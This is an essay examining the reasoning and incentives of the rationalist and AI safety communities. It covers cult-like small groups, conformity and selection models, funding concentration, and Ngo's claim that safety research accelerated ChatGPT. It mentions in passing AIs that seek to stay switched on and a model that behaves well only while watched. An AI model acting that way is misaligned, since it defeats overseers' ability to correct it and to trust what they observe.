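titotal, the physicist who criticised the *AI 2027* model, offered a different explanation under Habryka's post. Effective altruism and rationalism are not cults, titotal argued, because they have no controlling leader and nobody stops people from leaving. But they contain many of the ingredients: a mission to save the world, costly signs of membership, special vocabulary, odd rituals, a tendency to live and work with other members, revered texts, an expected apocalypse, and the belief that the rest of the world is crazy. If an unethical or unwell person brings these ingredients into a group house or a small company, only conformity and control are missing.

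Habryka replied that a list of cult traits doesn't explain how anything happens. He argued that religions and universities are also full of rituals and jargon, and that FTX did enormous harm without being much of a cult. He preferred explanations based on conformity, insecurity and novelty. titotal answered that far more of the bad cases seemed to come from rationalists than from other effective altruists, and far more from the San Francisco Bay Area than from elsewhere. A member of a university group in Belgium, by contrast, has friends outside the movement and probably doesn't accept the whole worldview.

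That explains the geography better than a general wish to fit in, which people in Belgium presumably share. But Habryka's model can explain some of it, because Bay Area rents are so high that leaving a group can mean losing one's home. Brennan notes that the area also has a long tradition of intense psychological groups outside the rationalist community. And it has an unusually large number of rationalists, so even an average rate of trouble would produce more cases there. Nobody in the exchange compared the number of cases with the number of members. Leverage fits Habryka's account better than titotal's, since its worst groups didn't need a domineering leader.

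The community may also weaken people's ordinary sense of alarm. A commenter, Michael_PJ, pointed out that its members enjoy unconventional ideas and try to judge them on their merits. Most people would run from someone who proposed a house under quasi-military discipline with himself as ruler, but someone used to such discussions might wonder whether it was a clever way to build a productive team. Brennan similarly warns against combining the rationalist virtues of acting on the full implications of one's beliefs and being willing to break rules.

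This explanation accounts for the content of the beliefs, including why the group competed over decision theory, which few groups do. Habryka's model mostly leaves that content open, because members of any group can compete over devotion. This explanation also fits Snyder more easily, because one person can follow a bad argument alone. It explains less well why some of Leverage's research groups stayed normal and others did not, though they shared a building and had the same theory available to them.

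It also suggests an objection to Habryka's model, that the opposite may be true and the people who want to fit in are the sane ones. Many churchgoers come for the company and quietly ignore any doctrine that would disrupt their lives. On this view, the dangerous member is the one who takes the doctrine literally and doesn't care what the other members think. Habryka can reply that the wish to fit in restrains members of a moderate congregation but makes members of an extreme one more extreme. That's plausible, but he then needs a way to identify the extreme groups in advance. Insecurity and isolation are the obvious signs to look for, and Benton House shows that insecurity alone isn't enough.

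Looking for one cause may also be a mistake. Sarah Levin, another commenter, argued that a huge financial crime, an employee's nervous breakdown and an attack on a landlord have too little in common to share one. The evidence partly supports her. Conformity fits Leverage best, probably mattered less to the fraud at FTX, and is hard to assess in LaSota's circle.

### What small groups reveal about the wider community

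Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, some of which seem to have done no harm. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Without a count of similar groups in other communities, such as musicians or start-up founders, we can't tell whether half a dozen is a lot.

These groups also differed from the wider community in that their members often lived together, kept secrets and heard few outside opinions. These differences seem to have mattered most. In Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, the leader, Brent Dill, would ask several followers about a complaint against him. If three agreed with it and a fourth did not, he would send the fourth to talk to the person who had made it. Nobody has this kind of control over what LessWrong's readers hear. For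 example, titotal has criticised both Yudkowsky and the Sequences on the site and received many upvotes.

Upvotes for critics are good evidence against strong conformity on the forum, but weaker evidence about offices and shared houses, where people know each other and can lose more by disagreeing. Some of what they can lose is money, and fear of criticising an employer is a separate cause from wanting to be liked. The most worrying case is a person whose job, home and friends all come from the community. Even if the people around them are kind, that person is closer to the position of a Leverage researcher than someone who only reads the forum is.

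Conformity doesn't have to produce anything dramatic to damage a group's reasoning. Weatherall and O'Connor add a wish to conform to the kind of model that Mayo-Wilson and colleagues used, in which researchers choose between treatments and learn from their neighbours' results. Treatment A works half the time and B slightly more often, but the researchers don't know this at first. A researcher values A at

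*k*(*a* − *b*) + *q*

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of neighbours who last chose A and B, *q* is the researcher's estimate of how often A works, and *k* is the strength of the wish to conform. The formula for B swaps *a* and *b* and uses the estimate for B.

Suppose a researcher correctly believes that treatment B works 55% of the time and treatment A 50%, an advantage of 0.05 for B. If one more neighbour chooses A than B, conformity favours A by 2*k*. With *k* = 0.1, that is 0.2, four times B's advantage, so the researcher chooses A. With *k* = 0.0005, nine neighbours who all choose A add only 0.009, so the researcher chooses B.

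The 2023 version of *Conformity in Scientific Networks* reports simulations of ten researchers. All ten settled on the better action 96% of the time when *k* was 0.0005, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when it was 0.1. At the higher value, all ten chose the same action in 99% of runs, but they all believed in that action in only about 16%. An outsider would usually have seen complete agreement and missed the private doubts.

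The shape of the network also mattered. With strong conformity, researchers arranged in a ring all chose the better action 87% of the time. Adding one central person connected to everyone reduced this to 57%. In a ring, someone on the border between two camps has one neighbour in each, so the social pressures cancel out and she chooses based on the evidence. When only one link connected two tightly knit groups, they often settled on different actions and stayed there. The person with the link could learn that the other group was right, but she still went along with her own group, so she never produced the results that might have persuaded it.

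The model doesn't measure how strongly people in AI safety wish to conform, and Weatherall and O'Connor say only that a lasting split between groups could happen. They are more confident that conformity generally makes groups less accurate, because it did so in nearly all their simulations. The harm was smaller when one action was much better than the other, and when researchers sometimes ignored their neighbours and took the action they privately thought was better.

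Mohseni and Williams (2019), in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, people state opinions instead of choosing treatments, and listeners allow for the possibility that a speaker is just conforming. Each person gives weight α to the truth and 1 − α to agreeing with their neighbours, and assigns probability *P* to a claim. If all their neighbours reject the claim, they will endorse it only when α*P* is more than ½. Someone with an α of 0.6 must be over 83% sure, and someone with an α of 0.5 or less will never dissent. Listeners therefore learn much more from a lone dissenter than from another person who agrees with the group. As long as some people care almost entirely about the truth, the group eventually finds it, though progress is slowest when everyone is connected only to one central person.

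The two models differ mainly in where evidence comes from. In Mohseni and Williams's model, speakers keep receiving new evidence whatever they say, while in Weatherall and O'Connor's, researchers learn nothing new about a treatment that nobody around them uses. Forecasts of AI progress resemble the first case, because companies will keep releasing AI systems whatever LessWrong's readers say. Research strategy is closer to the second, because an approach that nobody tries produces no results.

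## Who joins and which ideas spread

A community can become nearly unanimous by recruiting people who already agree, or by passing on some ideas more readily than others, even if all its members think for themselves and nobody minds disagreement. Both are selection effects, which don't require anyone to change their mind.

### How recruitment produces agreement

Suppose 1,000 people read an argument that AI could cause human extinction, and 200 of them accept it. Half of those 200 go to work on AI safety. So do 1 in 50 of the other 800, perhaps because they find the technical problems interesting. The field then has 100 members who accept the argument and 16 who don't, so 86% of its members accept it, compared with 20% of the readers.

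A journalist could truthfully report that 86% of specialists accept the argument, and most people would take this as the verdict of those who know the subject best. But the figure depends heavily on who wanted the jobs. The persuaded were 25 times as likely to join as the unpersuaded (1/2 against 1/50), and this multiplies the odds of agreement:

odds in the field = odds among readers × 25

If readers persuaded by an argument were 25 times as likely to join a field as other readers, 57% of the field would accept the argument even if it had persuaded only 5% of readers. If it had persuaded half of them, 96% of the field would accept it. Agreement among specialists is therefore weak evidence when people join a field because they accept its conclusion, but it is still some evidence, since better arguments produce more agreement. Correcting for this effect requires knowing how much more likely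 persuaded people are to join, which is unknown for AI safety. If moderates join and later leave, the share of the field that agrees would be even higher.

People can also pass through the filter several times. An essay quoted in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* describes someone who hears a first round of arguments for an unusual claim. If they find the arguments weak, they lose interest. If they find them strong, perhaps partly by luck, they raise their remaining objections and hear a second round. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the advanced arguments believe the claim, even if most people picked at random would not believe it after hearing all the arguments.

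The essay also explains why believers feel so secure. Suppose an argument has five steps, and 80% of the people who reach each step accept it. Out of 1,000 readers, 200 give up at the first step, 160 at the second, and so on, which leaves 328 who accept the whole argument. Sceptics outnumber believers about two to one, but when believers hear any one sceptic's objection, they find that four out of five people who considered it weren't troubled by it.

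This selection effect is most dangerous when nothing outside the argument can show that it is wrong. A comment titled *In group "consensus" could just be selection effects* lists claims that rest on this kind of qualitative reasoning, including that an AI could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that AIs with very different goals would seek similar means, such as staying switched on. It also lists judgments about who should do the research, when people base them on having agreed with someone's earlier arguments. A field that chose its experts that way would select people for their conclusions both when they join and when it decides who counts as an expert.

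### Are the persuaded better informed?

Medicine also attracts people who already accept its conclusions. People who don't believe in germs rarely apply to medical school, but that isn't evidence against germ theory. The 100 who joined may likewise have understood something that the others missed, or learned more after joining.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who work on AI or study it at graduate level. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A gap like this would appear if safety research mainly drew people who already believed the risks were serious, but also if safety researchers knew more about the risks. The sample included only about ten safety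 researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme. Roughly 10% of the people Field emailed took part.

Field suspects that a lot of scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. Of the sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with different goals would seek similar means, or knew only the name. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come before the knowledge.

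The survey included an experiment designed to compare how people react to different arguments. Field randomly assigned each person one of four short readings, three about the dangers of technology and one ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their views before and after. Concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. This hints that ignorance isn't the main obstacle, because if it were, a good introduction should probably have raised concern more. But reading an excerpt for a few minutes is very different from knowing the literature, and only 87 people got that far in the survey.

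The 2022 forecasting tournament made people with opposing views listen to each other for much longer. Ezra Karger, who helped to run it, reports the results in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The AI experts' estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. People recruited because they already accepted a conclusion would probably have heard fewer good objections to it, which would explain why the experts moved further. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, though, because the news at the time may have caused it and many more experts than superforecasters dropped out. He also calls the experts a "convenience sample", so selection had already affected who took part.

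The experts forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, which supports the idea that the people who were persuaded are better informed. But that advantage may not extend to forecasts of extinction, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no association between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk.

Outsiders are also a selected group. A commenter under *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* suggested that people who overestimate the risk are more likely to become safety researchers, and another replied that selection affects both groups. Someone who thinks the danger is absurd has little reason to spend a year studying it, so widespread disbelief among people who never looked closely is weak evidence too.

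Defenders of the field also point to the weakness of the criticism it receives. One commenter on *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* had seen some critics address most of the real points, but none make a convincing case that AI isn't extremely risky. The reply was that bad criticism is some evidence for the field's arguments, but the filter limits how much anyone can learn from it, since the people who could have written the best criticism may have lost interest after the first round. One remedy would be to pay such people to assess the arguments.

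### Worries that nobody can settle

Ben Garfinkel, who drew up the list of Yudkowsky's mistakes, describes a similar filter that acts on worries instead of people. When someone first hears of a possible threat to humanity, it may be reasonable to assume roughly a 10% chance that it ends in disaster by default. If research could then clarify the risk, it would make the threat look less serious nine times out of ten. For climate change, researchers have tested models and a historical record, so they can rule out many possibilities. For AI that escapes human control, they have loose analogies, abstract arguments and the behaviour of current systems, which may be quite unlike future ones.

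After a few decades, the biggest worries will tend to be the ones that nobody could investigate properly. Garfinkel thinks the community's special concern about AI might mostly reflect this. He doesn't conclude that the concern is irrational. A person can expect that they would probably be reassured if they understood AI better and still worry about it most, because without that understanding they can't rule out that the truth is terrifying.

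### Do typical members decide what spreads?

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who writes on LessWrong, argued in 2024 that a field's typical members, much more than its best ones, determine which ideas spread. He called this the "median researcher problem". In his main example, most people in a field understand statistics poorly. The best researchers can tell that a popular study is worthless, but they are few, and everyone else keeps citing it.

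Wentworth's evidence was thin, as he acknowledged. He pointed out that people had warned about bad statistics long before the replication crisis, with little effect, and that the fields with the worst replication rates tend to attract students with lower IQs. But those fields also study noisier things, such as human behavior, which is hard to predict even for brilliant researchers. Some researchers apparently knew their methods were shaky and kept using them to get published, which is a problem of incentives rather than ability.

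He argued that a small community whose typical member is unusually capable could outperform a whole academic field, and that LessWrong seemed to be such a community. One reader called this kind of story "self-serving nonsense" and pointed out that academia is also full of intelligent people with norms about statistics. His claim also implies that if typical members choose the ideas, a community that grows quickly by taking in beginners will get worse at choosing, even if its best thinkers are as good as ever.

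Critics also doubted the mechanism, because influence is rarely equal. Suppose 10 people in a field of 100 can spot a certain flaw. If everyone has an audience of 50, the 10 who see the flaw reach 500 people and the 90 who miss it reach 4,500. But if each of the 10 has an audience of 1,000, they reach 10,000 people, more than twice as many as the other 90. LessWrong is closer to the unequal case. Established users' votes count for more, a few staff choose which posts go out by email, and when Clarke and McCaffary asked people whose views on AI timelines they followed, a few names dominated the answers.

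Typical members may also be able to recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves. A mediocre engineer can see whose aircraft flies and copy the design. The median researcher problem should therefore be worst where failure is hard to see. Satellite navigation works only if the physics behind it is right, or very nearly, but a psychologist can publish a finding about how to sit before a job interview even if sitting that way has no effect on who gets hired. Failure is easy to see in some AI safety work and hard to see in the rest, since anyone can test whether a technique makes today's models behave better, but not whether it would control a system far more capable than its makers.

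A more basic objection is that bad ideas may not matter much even if they are popular. Experimental History's *Science is a strong-link problem* contrasts car engines, which fail if one part fails, with music, where people listen to what they like and ignore the rest. If science is like music, its progress depends on the best work, and bad papers do little harm. Music works this way because listeners can tell what they like. Researchers can ignore bad work only if they can recognize it, and Wentworth claims that most of them can't.

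Wentworth's account probably explains large academic fields better than it explains LessWrong. It also partly conflicts with the complaint about deference, because if everyone follows a few leaders, typical members choose the ideas only indirectly, by choosing the leaders. But someone who can't judge an argument may not be much better at judging the person who makes it.

### How true reports mislead

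Zack Davis shows in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* that people can mislead one another without saying anything false. Suppose a coin lands on one side two-thirds of the time, and that side is initially equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

If she had planned to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, raising them from even to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if she reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they fall to 1 to 16, a probability of 6%. The same true report should therefore lead you to opposite conclusions, depending on how she chose what to tell you. With enough flips, she could convince a trusting listener that the coin favours either side.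 Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time will produce about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and she could report only those.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a newcomer asks all 116 members of the imaginary field which consideration influenced them most. They answer honestly, and he hears 100 reasons to worry about AI and 16 reasons not to. If he treats these as a fair sample of the existing arguments, he will be far too confident. Davis notes that one biased reporter is easy to catch because her reports differ from everyone else's. When well-meaning people all leave out the same things, no differing report exists to reveal the omission.

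Davis also modelled a group in which people get into trouble unless they report at least three welcome facts for every unwelcome one. Nine facts bear on a decision: three welcome, three unwelcome and three neutral. He scores the discussion by its entropy, which is highest when all nine facts get equal attention:

- equal attention to all nine facts scores log₂ 9, or 3.17;
- partisans who suppress the unwelcome facts score log₂ 6, or 2.58;
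- people who each risk mentioning one unwelcome fact score 3.03, as long as they don't all pick the same one.

So a group may lose little if its members differ in what they leave out, though Davis warns readers not to take his invented assumptions too seriously. His remedy, telling people how you chose what to report, is more widely useful. If a writer admits to having collected only the arguments for short timelines, readers can correct for that.

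Some evidence suggests that hearing only one side makes a large difference. AI Impacts, a research group, ran a casual survey of how the American public responds to arguments about AI risk, and adding counterarguments reversed the arguments' effect. The counterarguments weren't necessarily good, since people may have reacted simply to there being an objection. One response to the survey proposed following each counterargument with a reply, which might cancel out the counterargument's effect.

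### Do dramatic claims travel further?

Critics also suspect that frightening or exciting claims spread further than dull ones of equal merit. This probably happens on LessWrong to some extent. *AI 2027* quickly found a huge audience, perhaps partly because it tells a dramatic story about superintelligence. But the importance of the subject or the quality of the writing could also explain its popularity, and anecdotes like this can't show how much each mattered.

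In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, Kniejski (2025) studied posts published on both LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Kniejski treated a post's karma on the Effective Altruism Forum as a measure of its quality, and estimated how much LessWrong karma each point was worth in different categories. Posts about AI safety gained more LessWrong karma per point than posts about other causes. Within AI safety, posts about risks, predictions, stories and hypothetical scenarios gained the most, ahead of news and practical posts such as career advice.

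This is consistent with the charge but far from proves it. Kniejski also used the winning category for any AI safety post that didn't fit elsewhere. It held 71 posts, compared with 32 factual and 31 practical ones, and could have included calm arguments that the risk is low as well as stories about the end of the world. Job advertisements may do badly on LessWrong simply because its readers come for ideas. The method also compares two forums rather than two styles of writing, so it would not detect a preference for drama that readers of both forums shared equally.

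Dubach (2026), in *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, used language models to classify 32,000 posts on Hacker News, a neighbouring forum popular with programmers, and found that negative posts did better. Dubach counted criticism of technology and scepticism about companies' announcements as negative, and found most of it substantive, so negative posts weren't necessarily alarming. A preference for such criticism would help people who debunk frightening forecasts as much as people who make them. Dubach also thinks that controversial subjects probably attract both negative writing and attention, so tone may explain only part of the difference.

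Dramatic claims may not be more persuasive, even if they spread further. The four readings in Field's experiment included a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and a more measured excerpt by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. People rated Russell's the most convincing, although the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They read whichever text Field gave them, but on a forum many more people might have clicked on Aschenbrenner's.

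## Money, jobs and access to power

Many people who worry about AI work for the companies that build it, own shares in them, or depend on a few large donors. Critics suspect that these ties make people quicker to accept some conclusions and more reluctant to voice others. Richard Ngo, who did safety research at DeepMind before joining OpenAI, has made the most detailed case. He argues that safety researchers did a lot to speed up the technology they feared, and that the community let this happen because so few people dared to criticise those in charge.

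### Saying, believing and keeping quiet

Incentives can distort a group's reasoning in three ways. Some people say things they don't believe because it benefits them, like a researcher who calls an ordinary product a safety project because safety projects attract staff. Others sincerely come to believe what benefits them through motivated reasoning, which means accepting arguments because their conclusions are welcome or profitable. Others recognize the group's mistakes but keep quiet because they could lose a job or a grant by speaking up.

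As with conformity, asking people in private could expose insincerity and silence but not self-deception. To find that, someone has to check the arguments.

Silence can mislead outsiders even if everyone who speaks is honest. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers think its work is dangerous and 60 don't. If one in ten of the worried researchers and half of the others discuss this publicly, outsiders hear from 4 worried people and 30 unworried ones. They will think 12% of the researchers are worried, when the true figure is 40%.

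### Who pays for AI safety

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a regularly updated list, gives these figures for it and three other funders. Some money may be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
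| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied 82% of these four funders' money in 2025 and expects to supply 59% in 2026. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) says it gives at least ten times as much as almost every other AI safety funder. In 2025 it did give at least ten times as much as Macroscopic, and as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave about $34 million that year, mostly for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). But it gave less than seven times as much as Longview in 2025, and it expects to give less than three times as much in 2026.

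Funding is becoming less concentrated, though one of the new donors is the nonprofit attached to OpenAI. An organisation that lost Coefficient Giving's support would still have few places to find as much money, and its staff can know this without anyone threatening to cut its funding.

Shares in AI companies may matter even more. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* puts the Anthropic wealth connected with effective altruism at $27–76 billion, after allowing for risk, when the company was worth $380 billion. The wiki is machine-written, and the estimate is rough and covers much more than safety staff's shares. But even the low figure is 27 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. At 7–20% of the company's value, this wealth would grow by $7–20 billion for every $100 billion Anthropic gained in value. People who hope for donations from Anthropic's shareholders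 therefore also have a stake in the company's success.

AI companies also employ many of the field's researchers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from 2023, used an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers and counted about seven on OpenAI's team for supervising advanced AI. By early 2026, a researcher who had helped design the companies' voluntary safety policies judged that Anthropic alone employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. With such a weighting, a minority of researchers can count as most of the talent. If Anthropic employed 30 of 100 researchers and each counted as much as three researchers elsewhere, its share would be 90/160, or 56%. The researcher also said that the community barely existed outside Anthropic, but a reader called this an exaggeration because many safety organisations are independent.

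These figures establish that people have a motive, but not that anyone has acted on it.

### How safety research helped to build ChatGPT

In AI safety, "alignment" means making an AI system pursue the goals people want it to, and "capabilities" means what the system can do. The community planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities. In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that this plan was easy to abuse. Almost any project helps in some imaginable future, so researchers could justify a project they wanted to do by focusing on the futures in which it helped. He calls the result "pragmatic alignment", a culture in which people accepted such arguments and almost never called out their misuse.

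Ngo's main example is OpenAI. Dario Amodei led the work on making its language models much larger, and justified this partly by saying that safety researchers needed stronger models to study. Paul Christiano opposed this internally, as Ngo understands it, while Geoffrey Irving supported it. All three worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. They meant it as a first step towards supervising AI systems too capable for people to check directly, but according to Ngo, work on the next step rarely followed.

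RLHF did, however, make language models far more useful. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a small version to those of a model over 100 times larger that had learned only from examples of good answers. Another project, WebGPT, let a model search the web. Ngo remembers several safety-minded researchers joining because of the argument that models would be more honest if they could look things up. ChatGPT combined InstructGPT's methods with much of WebGPT's code, and its launch in 2022 drew many billions of dollars into AI.

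Christiano has since argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without RLHF, if OpenAI had trained it on good conversations. Ngo thinks the InstructGPT comparison refutes this. Beth Barnes, another researcher, points out that the small model had probably learned the tastes of the particular people who rated it, so the comparison may overstate how much RLHF helps.

Researchers also defended faster progress by pointing to an "overhang", a stock of unused computing power or unexplored ideas that could later cause a sudden jump. Suppose that steady research would take AI from useful to dangerous between 2030 and 2034. If researchers instead held back until 2034, computing might be so cheap that AI went from useful to dangerous in one year. AI would become dangerous later, but people would have less time to study systems that were nearly dangerous. A commenter under the essay defends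 this form of the argument.

Ngo complains that people cited the argument for using up spare hardware early to justify speeding up whatever they happened to work on. They assumed that something else would limit progress later, while their colleagues were removing that limit too. Many safety researchers now also take seriously the idea that better software alone could make AI improve explosively. If it could, using up spare hardware early did not improve safety.

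Ngo gives Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an example of someone whose behaviour contradicted his argument. Altman had told him that faster progress in algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would increase computing power, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman may have changed his mind or had several aims, but someone who mainly feared an overhang would be unlikely to want to build the factories.

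Ngo has good evidence that safety researchers contributed heavily to ChatGPT. His evidence about their motives is weaker, because he relies on memory and on what he thinks people would have done if they were sincere. For example, he originally said that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with scale. He withdrew the claim after commenters produced evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper's release for about six months and that Amodei had opposed publishing it.

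Not everyone at OpenAI accepted the justifications. A researcher from its reinforcement learning team remembers telling the people involved that web search was obviously a poor way to make AI safe. The researcher had also argued that another of these ideas was obviously terrible, and said "I told you so" when OpenAI's heavy investment in faster chips later became known. These objections don't seem to have been public at the time, so outsiders could not learn from them.

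### The same pattern at DeepMind and Anthropic

Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, whose leaders doubted that language alone could produce general intelligence. Ngo credits him with starting DeepMind's serious push into large language models. Irving and others then used RLHF to train a chatbot called Sparrow. They presented it as alignment work, and it later helped DeepMind develop Gemini. Some argued that language models were a safer route than DeepMind's usual approach, which trained AI by reinforcement learning in simulated worlds.

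Ngo doubts they were sincere, because RLHF is itself a kind of reinforcement learning. But fearing an AI that learns everything by pursuing rewards is consistent with using a little reinforcement learning to make a language model more polite. The people who made the argument may also have been right about language models.

Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic. In its first paper, the company described training a helpful, honest and harmless assistant as a direct attempt at alignment. Ngo objects that Anthropic was inventing the assistant, an ancestor of Claude, so that it would have something to make safe, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

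Ngo thinks the community trusted OpenAI too much and is now repeating the mistake with Anthropic. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* recounts how two of Anthropic's assurances failed. Many people had understood that the company would not release models more capable than its rivals', but Anthropic never made this a firm written promise, and the assurance lapsed in June 2024. In 2026, Anthropic also weakened its formal policy on when it would stop developing or releasing dangerous models. Ngo says that no employee resigned publicly over the company's decision to advance the frontier of AI capabilities.

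The same essay replies that trusting Anthropic was a mistake only if somebody had a better plan, and its author can't find one. But the author describes something the community could have demanded, a joint commitment by OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to pause at the same level of danger. The companies instead wrote separate policies with different thresholds. Even if a joint commitment would probably have failed, asking for one would have shown earlier how far the companies' assurances could be trusted.

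### Would AI be safer if they had stayed away?

Ngo's critics offer several innocent explanations. One is that capabilities were easier to advance. If a year's work produces either ten units of progress on capabilities or one on alignment, and most projects produce some of each, even an honest group may end up mainly advancing capabilities. Another is that warning people that AI will be enormously powerful makes some of them want to build it.

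Another reply is that nobody knows what would have happened without the safety researchers. Google, Meta, Nvidia and many universities would have continued their work. In July 2024, Meta's best open model was one point behind Anthropic's on an index of AI capabilities, and a year later xAI's Grok 4 matched one of OpenAI's leading models. But these companies could learn from ChatGPT and its successors, so these results don't show how fast they would have moved without those examples.

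Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on supervising advanced AI, gives the most thorough reply in the comments on *What just happened?*. He recognises himself in Ngo's account of Christiano and says he would have made the same choices. He accepts that he should change his own choices if Christiano's made things worse, but he doesn't think Ngo has shown that they did. He says today's models do far less damage than they could, and that they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can monitor it. Marks thinks language models were a safer path and RLHF was a sensible first step, though he agrees that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in hindsight.

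Another commenter doubts that this work helped much, because companies have commercial reasons to fix any problem their customers can see. On this view, safety researchers sped up both the fixes and the dangerous systems, and would have done more good by studying problems that the companies were likely to miss. It is plausible that companies would have fixed rude or useless answers anyway, but less clear that they would have fixed subtler faults, such as a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

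Some readers think it is good that Anthropic exists, even if it sped up AI. They argue that it has probably done more safety research than whichever company would have taken its place, and that it might support a pause. Ngo answers that this reasoning can be circular. If altruistic people should have power, then any gain in their power counts as an improvement, and they can always put off using it in ways that require personal sacrifice. He would think better of Anthropic if it had made scientific breakthroughs in alignment.

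Ngo says he isn't sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he is confident that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. A commenter, Lukas, objected that many researchers knew they might speed up AI and thought the benefits outweighed the harm, so Ngo would have to estimate both to show that they reasoned badly. Another commenter, Tom, replied that the researchers had originally promised to advance alignment faster than capabilities, and later justified their work as a way to put good people in charge.

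That shift is the best evidence for motivated reasoning, because the new goal suited people with good jobs at AI companies much better. But it isn't decisive. Lukas pointed out that MIRI's old plan had also meant giving well-meaning people great power, even though nobody was getting rich from that plan.

Other causes could have produced the same behaviour, including the general weakness at strategy that Wei Dai blames. Another commenter suspects that many safety researchers find AI exciting, since the community grew partly out of a movement that hoped superintelligence would cure death. Such researchers may help to build AI even if the pay is poor.

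### Pessimization

Ngo calls the tendency to achieve the opposite of one's goal "pessimization". It can happen indirectly, when people's efforts help others to do what they feared, as when warnings about AI inspired new AI companies. It can also be "perverse", when a group sabotages its own cause, perhaps because its members would lose their status or purpose if the problem went away. (He also uses the word for deliberate harm by an enemy.)

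*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that the concept of pessimization adds little. Campaigners work on problems that are already getting worse, so they are often present when things go wrong. They also make mistakes, and opportunists borrow their slogans. Some people heard that AI would be hugely important but missed the warning about danger. The essay says the fair comparison is with whoever would otherwise have taken the campaigners' place. In the case of AI safety, those people might have been technology enthusiasts who saw no danger. The essay also warns that the word could become an insult for anyone who tries something hard and fails, while people who never tried escape blame.

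Ngo agreed that the idea could demoralise people. He compared it to coordination failure, a concept that is useful even though each case also has its own explanation. He hopes to describe the mechanisms more precisely and says that failing to do so should count against the concept. At present the concept describes an outcome that bad luck, error and self-interest can all produce, so we can't tell from an example which of them was responsible.

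### Why so few people objected

Ngo thinks the community might have corrected these mistakes if it had been willing to question people's motives. Its norms favoured charity, which means reading other people's arguments in the best light and treating disagreements as honest mistakes. This works well when everyone is sincere. But if someone is defending a project because it pays, critics can only answer their arguments one at a time, and the person can keep coming up with new ones.

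He gives himself as an example, saying that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. When he recently reread an old post criticising the community's silence about AI companies, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he was afraid that the community would alienate OpenAI. His account of his own motives is better evidence than his guesses about other people's, though it is still one person's interpretation of his past self.

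A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff describes more formal pressure, beginning in 2018. Staff advised researchers that, if asked about extinction, they should dismiss it as science-fiction alarmism, say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design", and move on to its benefits for health or the climate. Relaxing this advice took months of internal argument. The resistance came from middle managers who didn't understand how soon powerful AI might arrive, not from senior leaders. The writer was trained to be so cautious that they still won't say much about DeepMind's distrust of other companies.

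People outside the companies also keep quiet. A commenter under *Richard Ngo's Shortform* says some effective altruists hesitate to mention a conflict of interest publicly because they don't want to look like troublemakers. In December 2022, the month after FTX collapsed, someone told Oliver Habryka that everyone was reluctant to speak publicly because doing so was extremely risky for their organisations. Habryka replied that trust was collapsing while the leaders hid. He guessed speaking out might cost one or two billion dollars, but thought silence would cost far more. Lawyers may well have advised people to stay quiet too, so their silence doesn't prove they were protecting their friends or future grants.

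Staying away from the companies can be just as damaging. In early 2023, a small research group in Prague that includes Jan Kulveit discussed ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to work through problems. The group published none of these ideas because it feared speeding up AI. Kulveit says it got almost no credit for its restraint and, until recently, struggled to keep staff and raise money. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo became the community's best-known example of integrity by joining OpenAI and then leaving to warn people about it, and few people would have heard of him if he had refused to join.

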